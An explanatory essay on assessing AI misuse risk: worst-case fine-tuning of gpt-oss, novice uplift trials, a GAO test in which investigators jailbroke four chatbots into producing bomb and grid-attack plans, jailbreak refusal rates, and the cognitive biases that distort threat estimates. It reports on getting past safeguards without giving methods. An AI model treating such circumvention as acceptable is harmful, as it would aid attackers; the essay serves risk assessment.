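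The formula also assumes that the attacker can tell which attempt worked. A hacker often can, because they either get in or don't. A novice with a hundred different answers to a biology question may not know which is right. Wallace and colleagues had the model answer biology questions repeatedly and took the most common answer, but the scores did not improve. An evaluator who allows a hundred attempts in both fields therefore assumes much more about the biology attacker, who needs enough expertise to recognize a good answer.

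How much testers spend also affects the results. Zhang cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that models succeeded more often at hacking tasks when testers let them process more text per task. Tests with small budgets had therefore underestimated what a model could do for an attacker willing to pay for more processing.

A test that assumed the most patient and best-funded attacker possible wouldn't help a developer distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Given unlimited attempts, any model with any chance of success eventually succeeds, so almost every model would cross the threshold.

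### What an upper bound can settle

In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI simulated one very strong attacker instead of choosing between several. The argument is that if OpenAI's own researchers, with the company's best training methods and a large budget, can't raise a model's capabilities above a threshold, then people with less skill and money can't either. A low result therefore applies to the undergraduate, the criminal gang and the lone extremist.

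The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's biology tests, which covered practical laboratory knowledge, and it won by one point. On four further tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average. On those tests it also scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, when DeepSeek's model could browse the web.

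The hacking results were lower still. OpenAI trained the model on 264 practice puzzles, but its score on professional-level puzzles barely changed, and every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3. In simulated computer networks, where a model has to chain many steps, all the models failed every time unless the testers gave them hints. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to raise the hacking scores, but none added more than four percentage points.

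The assumption that attackers would remove the safeguards was reasonable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. It is harder to be sure that OpenAI's researchers did at least as well as any attacker could. Google warns in its framework that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than a developer puts into assessing the risk. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small, their supporting software was simple, and they didn't try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

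Attackers also get more time. People were downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than three million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems*. Someone who retrains one of those copies in 2028 can use the methods of 2028. OpenAI's own framework, published four months before the study, treats any one-time attempt to elicit a model's abilities as a lower bound, while Wallace and colleagues were looking for an upper bound. The two views are compatible if the upper bound applies to attackers weaker than OpenAI was in 2025, which is a narrower claim than a limit on what anyone will ever do with the model.

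The comparison with o3 shows that gpt-oss is below the High threshold only if OpenAI was right to put o3 below it. Most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for the steps an attacker would find difficult, so a model could do better or worse at the real task than its scores suggest.

Comparison with other open-weight models provides a different kind of reassurance, since attackers could already use those models. OpenAI didn't retrain them, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. But Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on this comparison alone, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually take open-weight models past a threshold.

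A result above the threshold would have been much harder to interpret. It would have shown that experts with a seven-figure computing budget could reach a dangerous level of capability, but OpenAI would have learned almost nothing about what a novice with a laptop could do. To find out more, the testers would have had to repeat the exercise with less money and less skill until the model fell below the threshold, then estimate how many people had the money and skill needed to reach it. That might be only a handful of groups if retraining took $5 million and a specialist team, but if it took $500 and an afternoon, having to retrain the model would stop hardly any attackers.

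Developers will probably face this situation more often. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as having High capability in biology. Wallace and colleagues think even small open-source models may reach that level if progress continues at a similar pace.

### Putting people in the attacker's place

When a threshold is defined by the help a model gives novices, the obvious test is a human uplift trial, which measures how much better novices do with the model than other novices do without it.

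Zhang describes one such trial from March 2026, by the data company Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley. The participants, all novices, worked on tasks that tested knowledge relevant to biosecurity. One group could use several advanced models, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini Deep Research. The control group had only internet search. The group with the models was about four times as accurate.

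The trial is good evidence that models help novices find and use knowledge that they couldn't easily get from a search engine. It also reflects realistic misuse, because an attacker can consult several companies' models. The models in the trial date from 2025, so current ones might help more.

How much a fourfold improvement in accuracy would help an attacker depends on the starting accuracy. In a hypothetical case, a novice's accuracy might rise from 5% to 20%, or from 20% to 80%. If ten independent answers all had to be correct for the plan to work, a novice with 20% accuracy would succeed about once in ten million tries, and one with 80% accuracy about once in nine.

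The participants also differed from real attackers in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The researchers gave them questions that an attacker would have to work out, but an attacker may also spend months on a project and care far more about the result than a volunteer does. The tasks tested only knowledge, so the result cannot show whether the novices could have done the physical work. OpenAI lists laboratory studies among its deeper checks, and a laboratory trial with a harmless substitute could test the physical work directly. Participants in such a trial still wouldn't have to obtain restricted materials or hide what they were doing.

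Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. The trial's baseline was internet search. OpenAI's threshold uses the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses the best models of 2023. A model could therefore offer much more uplift by OpenAI's standard than by Anthropic's, because the people in Anthropic's comparison already have some help from AI.

Trials like this are best suited to studying the weakest attackers. Researchers can recruit many novices, but they can't realistically recruit dozens of teams with millions of dollars each and have half of them design weapons without AI. For thresholds that involve experts, developers have to rely on red-teaming and tests of the model by itself.

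In the GAO test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, government investigators played the attacker. They randomly assigned each system to one of two scenarios, an attack with a homemade bomb or an attack on the US electrical grid, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). They used well-known techniques to get past the safeguards and had their plans within 12 hours. They checked the plans by doing research and surveillance and consulting the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad. All four companies told GAO they had since strengthened their safeguards.

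GAO tested each of the four systems once and succeeded every time, which is enough to show that a persistent person could get past the safeguards then in place. If the systems were equally easy to get past, the result would also be good evidence that the method worked at least 47% of the time, since a lower success rate would produce four successes in four tries less than 5% of the time. The result can't be used to rank the companies, and GAO did not disclose which system produced which plan.

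The test had no control group of investigators working without AI, so it measured the safeguards and not the uplift. Unlike the attacker in the gpt-oss study, GAO's investigators didn't retrain a model or spend heavily on computing. They used known methods and persisted, which far more people could do. For a question about ordinary users of a public chatbot, this less capable attacker is more informative than the worst one, because a success can't be dismissed as something only an expert could manage.

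### When a test cannot rule a capability out

If all four systems had refused GAO's investigators, the result would have been much less informative, because zero successes in four attempts would still have been compatible with a method that worked up to 53% of the time. A single success proves that something is possible, but showing that it is unlikely takes many failures, and even those only cover the methods that the testers tried. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Montreal institute Mila, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

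Anthropic ran into this problem the same month. Zhang recounts that even after extensive testing, the company could not confidently rule out that its new model Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible" with its existing methods.

The stronger the attacker in the threshold, the harder it is to establish an upper bound on what the model could help them do. To rule out that a model would help a novice, testers need to get more out of it than a novice could, which a company full of experts can usually manage. Ruling out help to a state programme would require them to match what a state's scientists could do with the model over years of work. If the attacker is strong enough, no company's testers can claim to be the most capable people who will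 ever use the model.

"Cannot rule out" is easy to misread as "probably can". The phrase describes the evidence, and it could apply to a model that has comfortably passed a threshold or to one that falls short in ways the tests don't detect. Anthropic's current policy partly avoids this problem by calling for a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, rather than proof that a model lacks a capability. Such an argument can rest on safeguards as well as on the model's limits. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

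OpenAI faced the same uncertainty with Astra and resolved it within weeks. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. While the question was still open, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's actions during training and testing.

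By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to cross the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that some of the answers had been in its training data, so they built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In separate sessions led by experts, it found new ways to break into a well-protected browser and operating system.

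The Critical threshold for hacking doesn't specify an attacker's skill. A model reaches it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention", or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Such a model supplies most of the skill itself, so whether the attacker is a novice or an expert matters much less than who has access, what they want and whether the safeguards stop them.

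OpenAI released Astra two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those rates applied independently to every attempt, a user's chance of succeeding at least once would rise from 8.5% with one attempt to 59% with ten on Astra, and from 41% to almost 100% on the older model. Refusals alone would therefore stop most casual users but not most persistent ones. OpenAI also monitors for misuse, applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and at first opened Astra's most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers.

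## How picturing an attack makes it seem more likely

People who estimate how often anyone will try to misuse a model may already have spent weeks working out how an attack would go. This preparation can affect their estimates. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people who have pictured an event often rate it as more likely, even when picturing it gave them no new evidence.

### Judging by what comes to mind

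*Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common things tend to be easier to remember than rare ones. Availability bias is the error that results when examples come to mind easily for another reason, such as being dramatic or recent.

In one study, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. Their median estimate was that first place was twice as common. Words that begin with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place.

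In another study, people heard a list of 39 names, either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or the reverse. One group recalled, on average, 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others. A second group of 99 people judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

Unlike these answers, an estimate of how likely an unprecedented attack is can't be checked by counting. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people judge such events by making up stories that lead to them, and consider an event likely if a plausible story comes to mind easily. One compelling story may also make it harder to think of stories that end differently. Tversky and Kahneman did not test this part of their account.

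Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested the effect of imagination more directly. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted. Students who also had to explain the imagined outcome gave much the same answers as those who only pictured it.

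*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of such studies, offers a reason for the effect. To imagine an outcome, people temporarily assume it is true and consider how well it would fit what they know. Assessors do this in a worst-actor thought experiment when they suppose that a hostile expert has the model. An assessor can therefore state the conclusion as a conditional and still become more convinced that the attack will happen.

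Imagining the same event repeatedly may add to this effect. *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, a brain-imaging study with 22 participants, reports an average plausibility rating of 2.93 for future events people had imagined often and 2.60 for those imagined less often. The difference is modest, but people who study one kind of attack professionally may imagine it for years.

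### When imagining makes an event seem less likely

Trying to imagine an outcome that is hard to picture can make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, first published in 1985, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Some read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the familiar symptoms made the disease seem more likely, while trying to imagine the hard-to-picture ones made it seem less likely.

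Researchers have found a similar effect with memory. *The Availability Heuristic*, by Kitzmann and Mistele, describes a 1991 study in which Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those who recalled twelve had more examples but rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because the last few had been so hard to recall. *The availability heuristic revisited* reports a later experiment with 28 students that supports this explanation. The students gave the lowest frequency estimates when they believed something irrelevant had made recall easier, and the highest when they believed something irrelevant had made it harder.

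A workshop that asks for one frightening attack may therefore leave people more worried than one that asks for twelve, if the participants struggle to think of the last few. The more serious problem is that an attack can be hard to picture simply because nothing like it has happened. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study in which people who managed land on flood plains seemed to treat the worst flood they had recently experienced as the largest they needed to worry about. Availability can thus make people overestimate the likelihood of familiar attacks and underestimate the likelihood of unfamiliar ones. Worst-actor thought experiments can help correct the underestimate.

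### Adding details

An attack with a named culprit, a motive and a method can't be more likely than an attack of any kind, because each detail rules out some of the ways an attack could happen. People who rate the more detailed event as more likely commit the conjunction fallacy.

In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman (1983, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*) described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned with social justice, to 142 students. They asked whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist, so the researchers changed the first option for another group to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Even then, 57% rated the feminist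 bank teller as more likely. Other researchers have reproduced the basic result many times, and most of the debate since has been about what it means.

Adding a motive, as stories about worst actors nearly always do, can have the same effect. In a study of 171 students, Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman who had once been convicted of smuggling and was under police investigation. Half the students ranked the likelihood of four possible findings, and 23% of them ranked his having killed an employee above his being a drug addict. The other half saw the same list, except that he had killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", and 50% ranked that above drug addiction. The added motive excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence, so it can only lower the probability.

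In July 1982, the researchers tested this on 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would completely suspend relations that year. The second group's average estimate was more than three times the first's (0.47% against 0.14%), even though its scenario required an invasion as well. These averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of very high answers.

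The two groups were different people, so no forecaster gave contradictory answers. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a real danger that the first had overlooked, in which case 0.14% was too low and the story improved the forecast. The experiment shows that at least one of the averages was wrong, but not which one. A forecaster who believes 0.47% for the story should give at least 0.47% for a break from any cause, and one who still believes 0.14% for the break has to lower the estimate for the story. After imagining an attack, assessors can apply the same check by estimating the chance of the same harm from any cause and comparing the two figures.

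According to Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such biases disappear when people are asked about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper partly supports him. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents wrongly gave a higher figure for the second. The error rate fell to 25% when they asked how many out of 100 men fitted each description. This remedy is harder to use for an unprecedented attack, because nobody can picture 100 comparable cases.

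### Dividing an event into parts

Adding details to a story is different from listing the ways something could happen. A list of five kinds of attack covers more possibilities than any one of them, and it may include some that people had forgotten. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, found that such lists also raise judged probability. Their theory is that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, by comparing the support they can think of for a claim with the support for its alternative:

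Judged probability = support for the claim / (support for the claim + support for the alternative)

Suppose that "a serious AI-assisted attack next year" brings to mind one unit of support, and "no such attack" brings to mind four. The judged probability of an attack is then 1/5, or 20%. Replacing the first description with a list of four kinds of attack, each of which brings to mind half a unit, raises support for an attack to two units and the judged probability to 2/6, or 33%. The probability rises even though the list describes the same event and adds no information about attackers.

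In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. They gave 58% for natural causes as a whole, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. They gave 32% for unnatural causes as a whole, but their estimates for the separate causes added up to 53%. More than nine in ten American deaths are from natural causes, so estimating causes separately made the total for natural causes more accurate and the total for unnatural causes less accurate.

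People might treat a detailed list as a hint from the researcher that the items on it are common. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. The digit was obviously no hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

An assessor who lists four kinds of attack, for example, can limit this effect by also listing reasons why no attack would happen, such as the attackers giving up, the police arresting them, or the plan failing.

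### Whether experts are immune

Professional knowledge seems to offer little protection. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital doctors descriptions of patients and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. On average, 91% of their direct comparisons put a combination of a likely and an unlikely symptom above the unlikely symptom alone. Almost all the doctors who were asked said they had understood the question as the researchers intended. Training in statistics helped more, at least when the comparison was obvious. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error about Linda.

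Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political experts' forecasts, asked specialists to imagine in detail different futures for countries such as Canada, including its breakup. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reports that they then gave these futures probabilities that added up to well over 100%. The effect was stronger among the flexible, self-critical thinkers who had generally made better forecasts, apparently because they were more willing to take each story seriously. Recruiting more open-minded assessors may therefore not solve the problem.

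None of these experiments involved people who assess AI risks, so any effect on them has to be inferred from students, doctors and political forecasters, and its size is unknown. In 2021, two United Nations bodies asked 27 specialists how likely terrorists were to use AI maliciously; 44% answered "very likely", 56% "somewhat likely" and nobody "unlikely". The specialists also rated fictional scenarios of such attacks, giving them average scores between 2.8 and 3.8 out of 5. The UN bodies acknowledged that they had found no evidence of terrorists using AI directly in an attack. The specialists may still have been right about the future, but no comparison group rated the same harms without the stories, so the exercise can't show whether the stories raised the scores.

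Such a test would be easy to run. A developer could randomly divide its assessors into two groups, ask one for the chance of a particular harm within five years, and ask the other for the chance of the same harm by a specified route within the same period. If the second group gave the higher figure, the developer would know that the estimates were inconsistent, because a harm can't be more likely to happen by one route than by any route.

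### Five steps, each fairly likely

Suppose a criminal group has decided to use a new model to attack a payment system, and its plan has five steps. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Chance of success, if the earlier steps worked | Chance that the plan gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| Get useful help despite the model's safeguards | 80% | 80% |
| Find a flaw in the payment system | 70% | 56% |
| Use the flaw to break in | 70% | 39% |
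| Stay unnoticed long enough to prepare | 60% | 24% |
| Cause the planned damage | 70% | 16% |

Every step is more likely to succeed than to fail, and the average chance is 70%, but the plan as a whole has only a 16% chance of success. Someone who judges the story by how believable its parts are could easily put the plan's chance close to 70%. Nobody has measured how people judge this particular story, and the experiments suggest only that their estimates will probably be too high.

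Tversky and Kahneman explain why the 84% chance of failure gets so little attention. An outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan that works, makes a better story than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan that fails. Here the plan can fail at any of five points, and none of those failures makes much of a story. A sixth step with a 70% chance of success would add detail to the story but lower its probability to 12%.

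Multiplication can also make an attack look too unlikely. The chances in the table have to be conditional on earlier success, because a group that has already found a flaw is probably more skilled than average. An analyst could also divide the plan into twenty small steps and get a tiny product, even if an attacker could skip half of them or find ways around them. And attackers can try again. With three independent attempts, this group would have a 42% chance of succeeding at least once. (Deliberately cautious estimates bring a different problem when an analyst multiplies them.)

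All these figures apply only if the group decides to attack, which is a given in the story. If the chance that it decides to attack in a given year is one in fifty, and it makes a single attempt, the chance of a successful attack that year is 0.3%.

### Misjudging a probability and ignoring it

People can misjudge an attack's probability, for example by thinking a one-in-a-thousand attack has a one-in-ten chance. They can also accept the figure of one in a thousand and then decide exactly as they would have if it were one in ten. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this second error probability neglect. He argues that when an outcome arouses strong emotions, people think about how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is.

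In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the answers were $7 and $10. The risk of a shock rose 99-fold, but the amount people would pay to avoid it rose by less than half. The researchers had told participants the probabilities, so they could hardly have misjudged them.

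Economists would normally expect the probability to matter much more. *Rediscovering Risk* explains that in expected utility theory, people weight each outcome by its probability. Kahneman and Tversky's later prospect theory replaces the probability with a function of it, which allows people to give small chances too much weight. The shock results suggest that this function is flatter for emotional outcomes, so people may underuse a probability without ignoring it.

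The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the conjunction fallacy. Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments in many countries, tried another experiment from Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper, in which people chose between money and a kiss from a film star, and did not reproduce the effect. This is a reason not to rely heavily on the shock result, though it doesn't refute it.

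Eric Johnson and colleagues found in 1993 that people would pay an average of $14.12 for flight insurance that covered death from terrorism, but only $12.03 for insurance that covered death from any cause, even though the second policy includes everything in the first. Perhaps the word "terrorism" made a fatal flight seem more likely, or perhaps it made people care less about how likely it was. The study measured what people would pay, so its results fit either explanation.

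Governments can make a similar mistake when they choose what to defend. Schneier (2005) complains in *Movie-Plot Threats* that officials guard against specific plots, such as anthrax spread from crop dusters, at the expense of broader protection. After a man hid a bomb in his shoes, airports began making passengers take theirs off. Readers of Schneier's blog objected that copycats are common after a famous attack, which is a good reason for a temporary measure. But an attacker who expects a shoe check can hide the bomb somewhere else, while better emergency services help whatever the method.

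Better estimates may correct a misjudged probability, but they won't help a group that doesn't use them. One way to tell which problem a group has is to ask what it would do if the probability were a hundred times lower. If it would do exactly the same thing, either the group didn't use the probability in its decision, or the precaution is worthwhile at both probabilities because it takes so little money or effort or because the harm would be so great.

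### When a story spreads

In the late 1990s, Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran described how this effect can spread beyond one person or group to a whole society. They called this an availability cascade, a "self-reinforcing process of collective belief formation". When someone describes a danger in public, other people can think of it more easily and so find it more plausible. Some of them repeat the description because they have come to believe it, and others because they don't want to seem indifferent. Each repetition makes the danger more familiar, and politicians come under pressure to respond.

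A cascade can start from a true claim or a false one. Either way, it makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because people hear the same claim from many sources. If ten reports warn of an attack but all rely on one laboratory demonstration, an assessor has only one piece of evidence.

Three British terrorism researchers applied the idea to AI in 2026. They warned that public concern about terrorists' use of generative AI could grow until it led to unproductive or even harmful decisions, and that spending time and money on hypothetical catastrophes leaves less for other counterterrorism work. They pointed to earlier alarms, including the fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction that helped justify the invasion of Iraq, and President Obama's warning in 2009 that acts of terror could come from "a few key strokes on the computer". They found no destructive cyberattack since then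 that anyone could confidently attribute to a terrorist organization, though terrorists had killed people with knives and vehicles in that time.

This history is a good reason to ask where a new alarm comes from, but it doesn't prove that concern about AI is a cascade. To show a cascade, researchers would have to trace how the warnings spread and find that people became more worried without learning anything new. The cyberterrorism comparison also has limits, because those attacks may have never come partly because attackers lacked skill, and AI models could now supply some of that skill.

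## How imagined attackers differ from real ones

People who imagine an attack may misjudge the attacker as badly as they misjudge the odds. Villain bias means imagining attackers as more able, determined or single-minded than real ones, or as the wrong kind of person. The term is a convenient label for several separate findings that psychologists have not traced to a single effect. The findings come from studies of students, judges, lobbyists and others who weren't assessing AI models, so nobody knows how strongly they apply to people who are.

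### Harm that looks larger because someone meant it

In 2013 the Princeton psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske asked 80 people to read about a chief executive whose poor investment had cut his employees' pay. Some read that he had done it on purpose and others that he had made a mistake. The employees lost the same amount of money in both versions, but people who thought it was deliberate rated the harm 39% higher, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

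One could defend that rating, since being cheated by an employer may hurt more than losing the money. The estimates in another of their experiments are harder to defend because there was a right answer. Ames and Fiske told 55 people about a town with a water shortage and briefly showed them a list of costs, such as $600 of lost crops, that added up to $2,862. People who blamed a drought gave an average estimate of $2,753, while people who thought a man had diverted the river on purpose gave an average of $5,120, which is 79% too high. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports that people still overestimated the total when the researchers paid them for accuracy, and when they could enter punitive damages separately.

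The drought comparison doesn't isolate intent, because one group read about a person and the other about the weather. Scientific American says the second group read about an accidental diversion, which would isolate intent better, but the Association for Psychological Science describes a drought. According to the blog post *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), the researchers could not test in this experiment whether a wish to blame someone explained the gap, as it largely did in some of their other experiments.

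Legal training doesn't seem to remove the effect. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and people without legal training all rated deliberate harms as more severe than accidental harms of an equivalent range. The gap was wider among the legal professionals, who gave lower ratings than the others to accidents but similar ratings to deliberate harms.

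This bias would inflate the estimate of how much harm each successful attack does. An assessor might, for example, assign a higher harm figure to the deliberate release of a pathogen than to a laboratory accident that killed the same number of people. There can be good reason to spend more on preventing the deliberate release, since an attacker who succeeds may try again. But that possibility belongs in the estimate of how many attempts there will be, and an assessor who also raises the harm figure counts it twice.

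### Opponents who seem stronger and more hostile

In political disputes, people tend to see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are. The political scientist Paul Sabatier and two colleagues called this the "devil shift" in a 1987 study of US land use policy. According to *Beliefs, social identity, and the view of opponents in Swedish carnivore management* (Nilsson, Sandström and Nohrstedt, 2020), that study found clear support for the claim that people distrust their opponents' motives, but only partial support for the claim that they exaggerate their opponents' power. *Dealing with bad guys* (Fischer, Ingold and colleagues, 2015) found a similar difference in nine Swiss policy processes. A study of Indonesian water policy supported both claims.

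It is hard to measure how much people exaggerate their opponents' power because there is no objective measure of that power. Nilsson and colleagues surveyed people involved in Swedish policy on wolves, bears and other large predators between 2013 and 2017. They compared each side's rating of its own power with its opponents' rating of it. If the opponents' rating was higher, they may have overrated that side, or the side may have underrated itself. Regular meetings between the sides did not reduce the devil shift over time.

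These results may not transfer well to terrorism. A hunter and a conservationist who think the worst of each other are probably both wrong. Someone planning a mass killing is malicious, so there is less room to exaggerate their malice. The devil shift is more relevant to people whose intentions are unclear.

In *The Sinister Attribution Error*, the Stanford psychologist Kramer (1994) studied how people interpret such unclear behaviour. He asked 204 business students to imagine eight situations in which another student might have betrayed their trust. For each situation, the students rated on a seven-point scale how likely it was that the other student had acted against them deliberately, and how likely it was that the behaviour had nothing to do with them.

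First-year students rated the hostile explanation 3.92 on average when the other student was a second-year, but 3.33 when the other student was also a first-year. Second-year students rated it about 3.4 in both cases. Kramer attributes the difference to newcomers feeling watched and judged, which makes them read more into what senior people do. The effect was small, and students overall still rated the innocent explanation as more likely (4.68 against 3.53). The situations were also imaginary, so there was no true explanation to check the ratings against.

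A company that monitors its chatbot for misuse has to make similar judgments when a user asks how a toxin works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten out of a million such questions come from people planning an attack. A filter that flags 90% of those and 1% of the innocent questions would flag about 10,000 questions, only nine of them from attackers. If the company assumed that every flagged question came from an attacker, it would be wrong more than 99.9% of the time, even though the filter is fairly accurate.

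In his 1997 book *Evil*, the social psychologist Roy Baumeister described a more general stereotype, the "myth of pure evil", in which a villain hurts innocent people on purpose and for pleasure, has always been that way, and belongs to some group other than one's own. Baumeister argues that people who do terrible things seldom fit this description. Most want something such as money or power, feel insulted, or believe they are serving a good cause. The book is an interpretation of history, crime research and experiments, and doesn't measure how far the myth distorts anyone's estimates.

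An attacker who wants something besides destruction may have reasons to hold back. In May 2003 a militant Saudi cleric issued a religious ruling that permitted the use of weapons of mass destruction against large numbers of American civilians. People who wanted destruction for its own sake would have had little need for such a ruling. But the ruling also shows why idealists can be so dangerous, because a cause that normally restrains its followers can come to justify almost anything.

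### What rich and determined groups achieved

Worst-actor scenarios about AI often involve a determined, well-funded group that has a chemical or biological weapon. Several determined, well-funded groups have existed, and some tried to build such weapons.

Aum Shinrikyo probably came closest to the imagined attacker. The sect had tens of thousands of followers and access to hundreds of millions of dollars, and it recruited scientists from among Japan's brightest graduates. On 20 March 1995, its members released a nerve agent in the crowded, enclosed Tokyo subway. The attack killed 13 people (12 or 14 by some counts).

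| Attacker | Resources | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Scientists, hundreds of millions of dollars | 13 deaths in the Tokyo subway in 1995 |
| Al-Qaeda | Substantial research spending in the 1990s and early 2000s | No serious chemical or biological capability in use |
| Al-Qaeda in Iraq | An established bomb-making network | Chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007; the blasts killed people, but the gas apparently did not |
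| Islamic State | Some 30,000 fighters and, at its peak, control of more people than live in New York City | Dozens of crude chlorine attacks, and weak mustard gas |
| Sender of the 2001 anthrax letters | One expert with access to secure government laboratories | Five deaths |

Smaller plots achieved even less. Militants tried to make ricin in Britain in 2003 and in Cologne in 2018, and in 2025 police in Gujarat, India, arrested a doctor who was carrying material for making it. None of them used it in an attack. But when police stop a plot early, it's hard to tell how far the plotters would have got.

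By comparison, Omar Mateen killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016 with semi-automatic weapons and no training from a terrorist group. He killed almost four times as many people as Aum's subway attack and about ten times as many as the anthrax letters.

Part of al-Qaeda's reputation came from its own leaders' claims. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, Osama bin Laden told a Pakistani nuclear scientist that he had material suitable for a nuclear weapon, which was almost certainly untrue. The scientist showed him a sketch of how to build a bomb, which is very far from having one. That November, bin Laden told a journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Terrorists want people to fear them, so their claims about their weapons are evidence of intent but only very weak evidence of capability.

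None of the four groups in the table managed to kill on the scale that worst-actor scenarios assume. But if each group's programme counts as one independent attempt, four failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to 53%, as they are for four failed attempts to get past a chatbot's safeguards. The details are more informative than the count. All four groups had time, money or territory and still struggled to turn dangerous materials into a weapon that worked well, which suggests that the difficulty was real and not just bad luck.

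### Why most terrorists choose simple weapons

The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal. A tree can offer food, a lookout or an escape from predators. Terrorism researchers apply the idea to technology, where an affordance is something a person can do with a tool, whether or not its designers intended it. For example, an Islamic State supporter used a truck to kill 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025.

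An affordance depends on the user as well as the tool. A virologist and a bomb-maker could do very different things with the same laboratory equipment. People can also see an affordance that isn't there. If a chatbot gives a militant a convincing but wrong recipe, the militant may waste months on it, and an assessor who counts the answer as help will overestimate the danger.

The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman proposed in 2007 that terrorists prefer weapons that are multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe for the user. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin later listed ten features of the technologies most useful to violent groups: they are cheap, mature, on general sale, effective, multi-purpose, adaptable, and easy to get, use, carry and hide.

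Only one of Clarke and Newman's nine criteria is about how much damage a weapon does. In worst-actor thought experiments, people focus mostly on that one and tend to take the other eight for granted. An engineered pathogen might score higher than any other weapon on destructiveness, but very low on being reliable, uncomplicated and safe. Guns, knives and vehicles score well on most of the list, and terrorists use them far more often.

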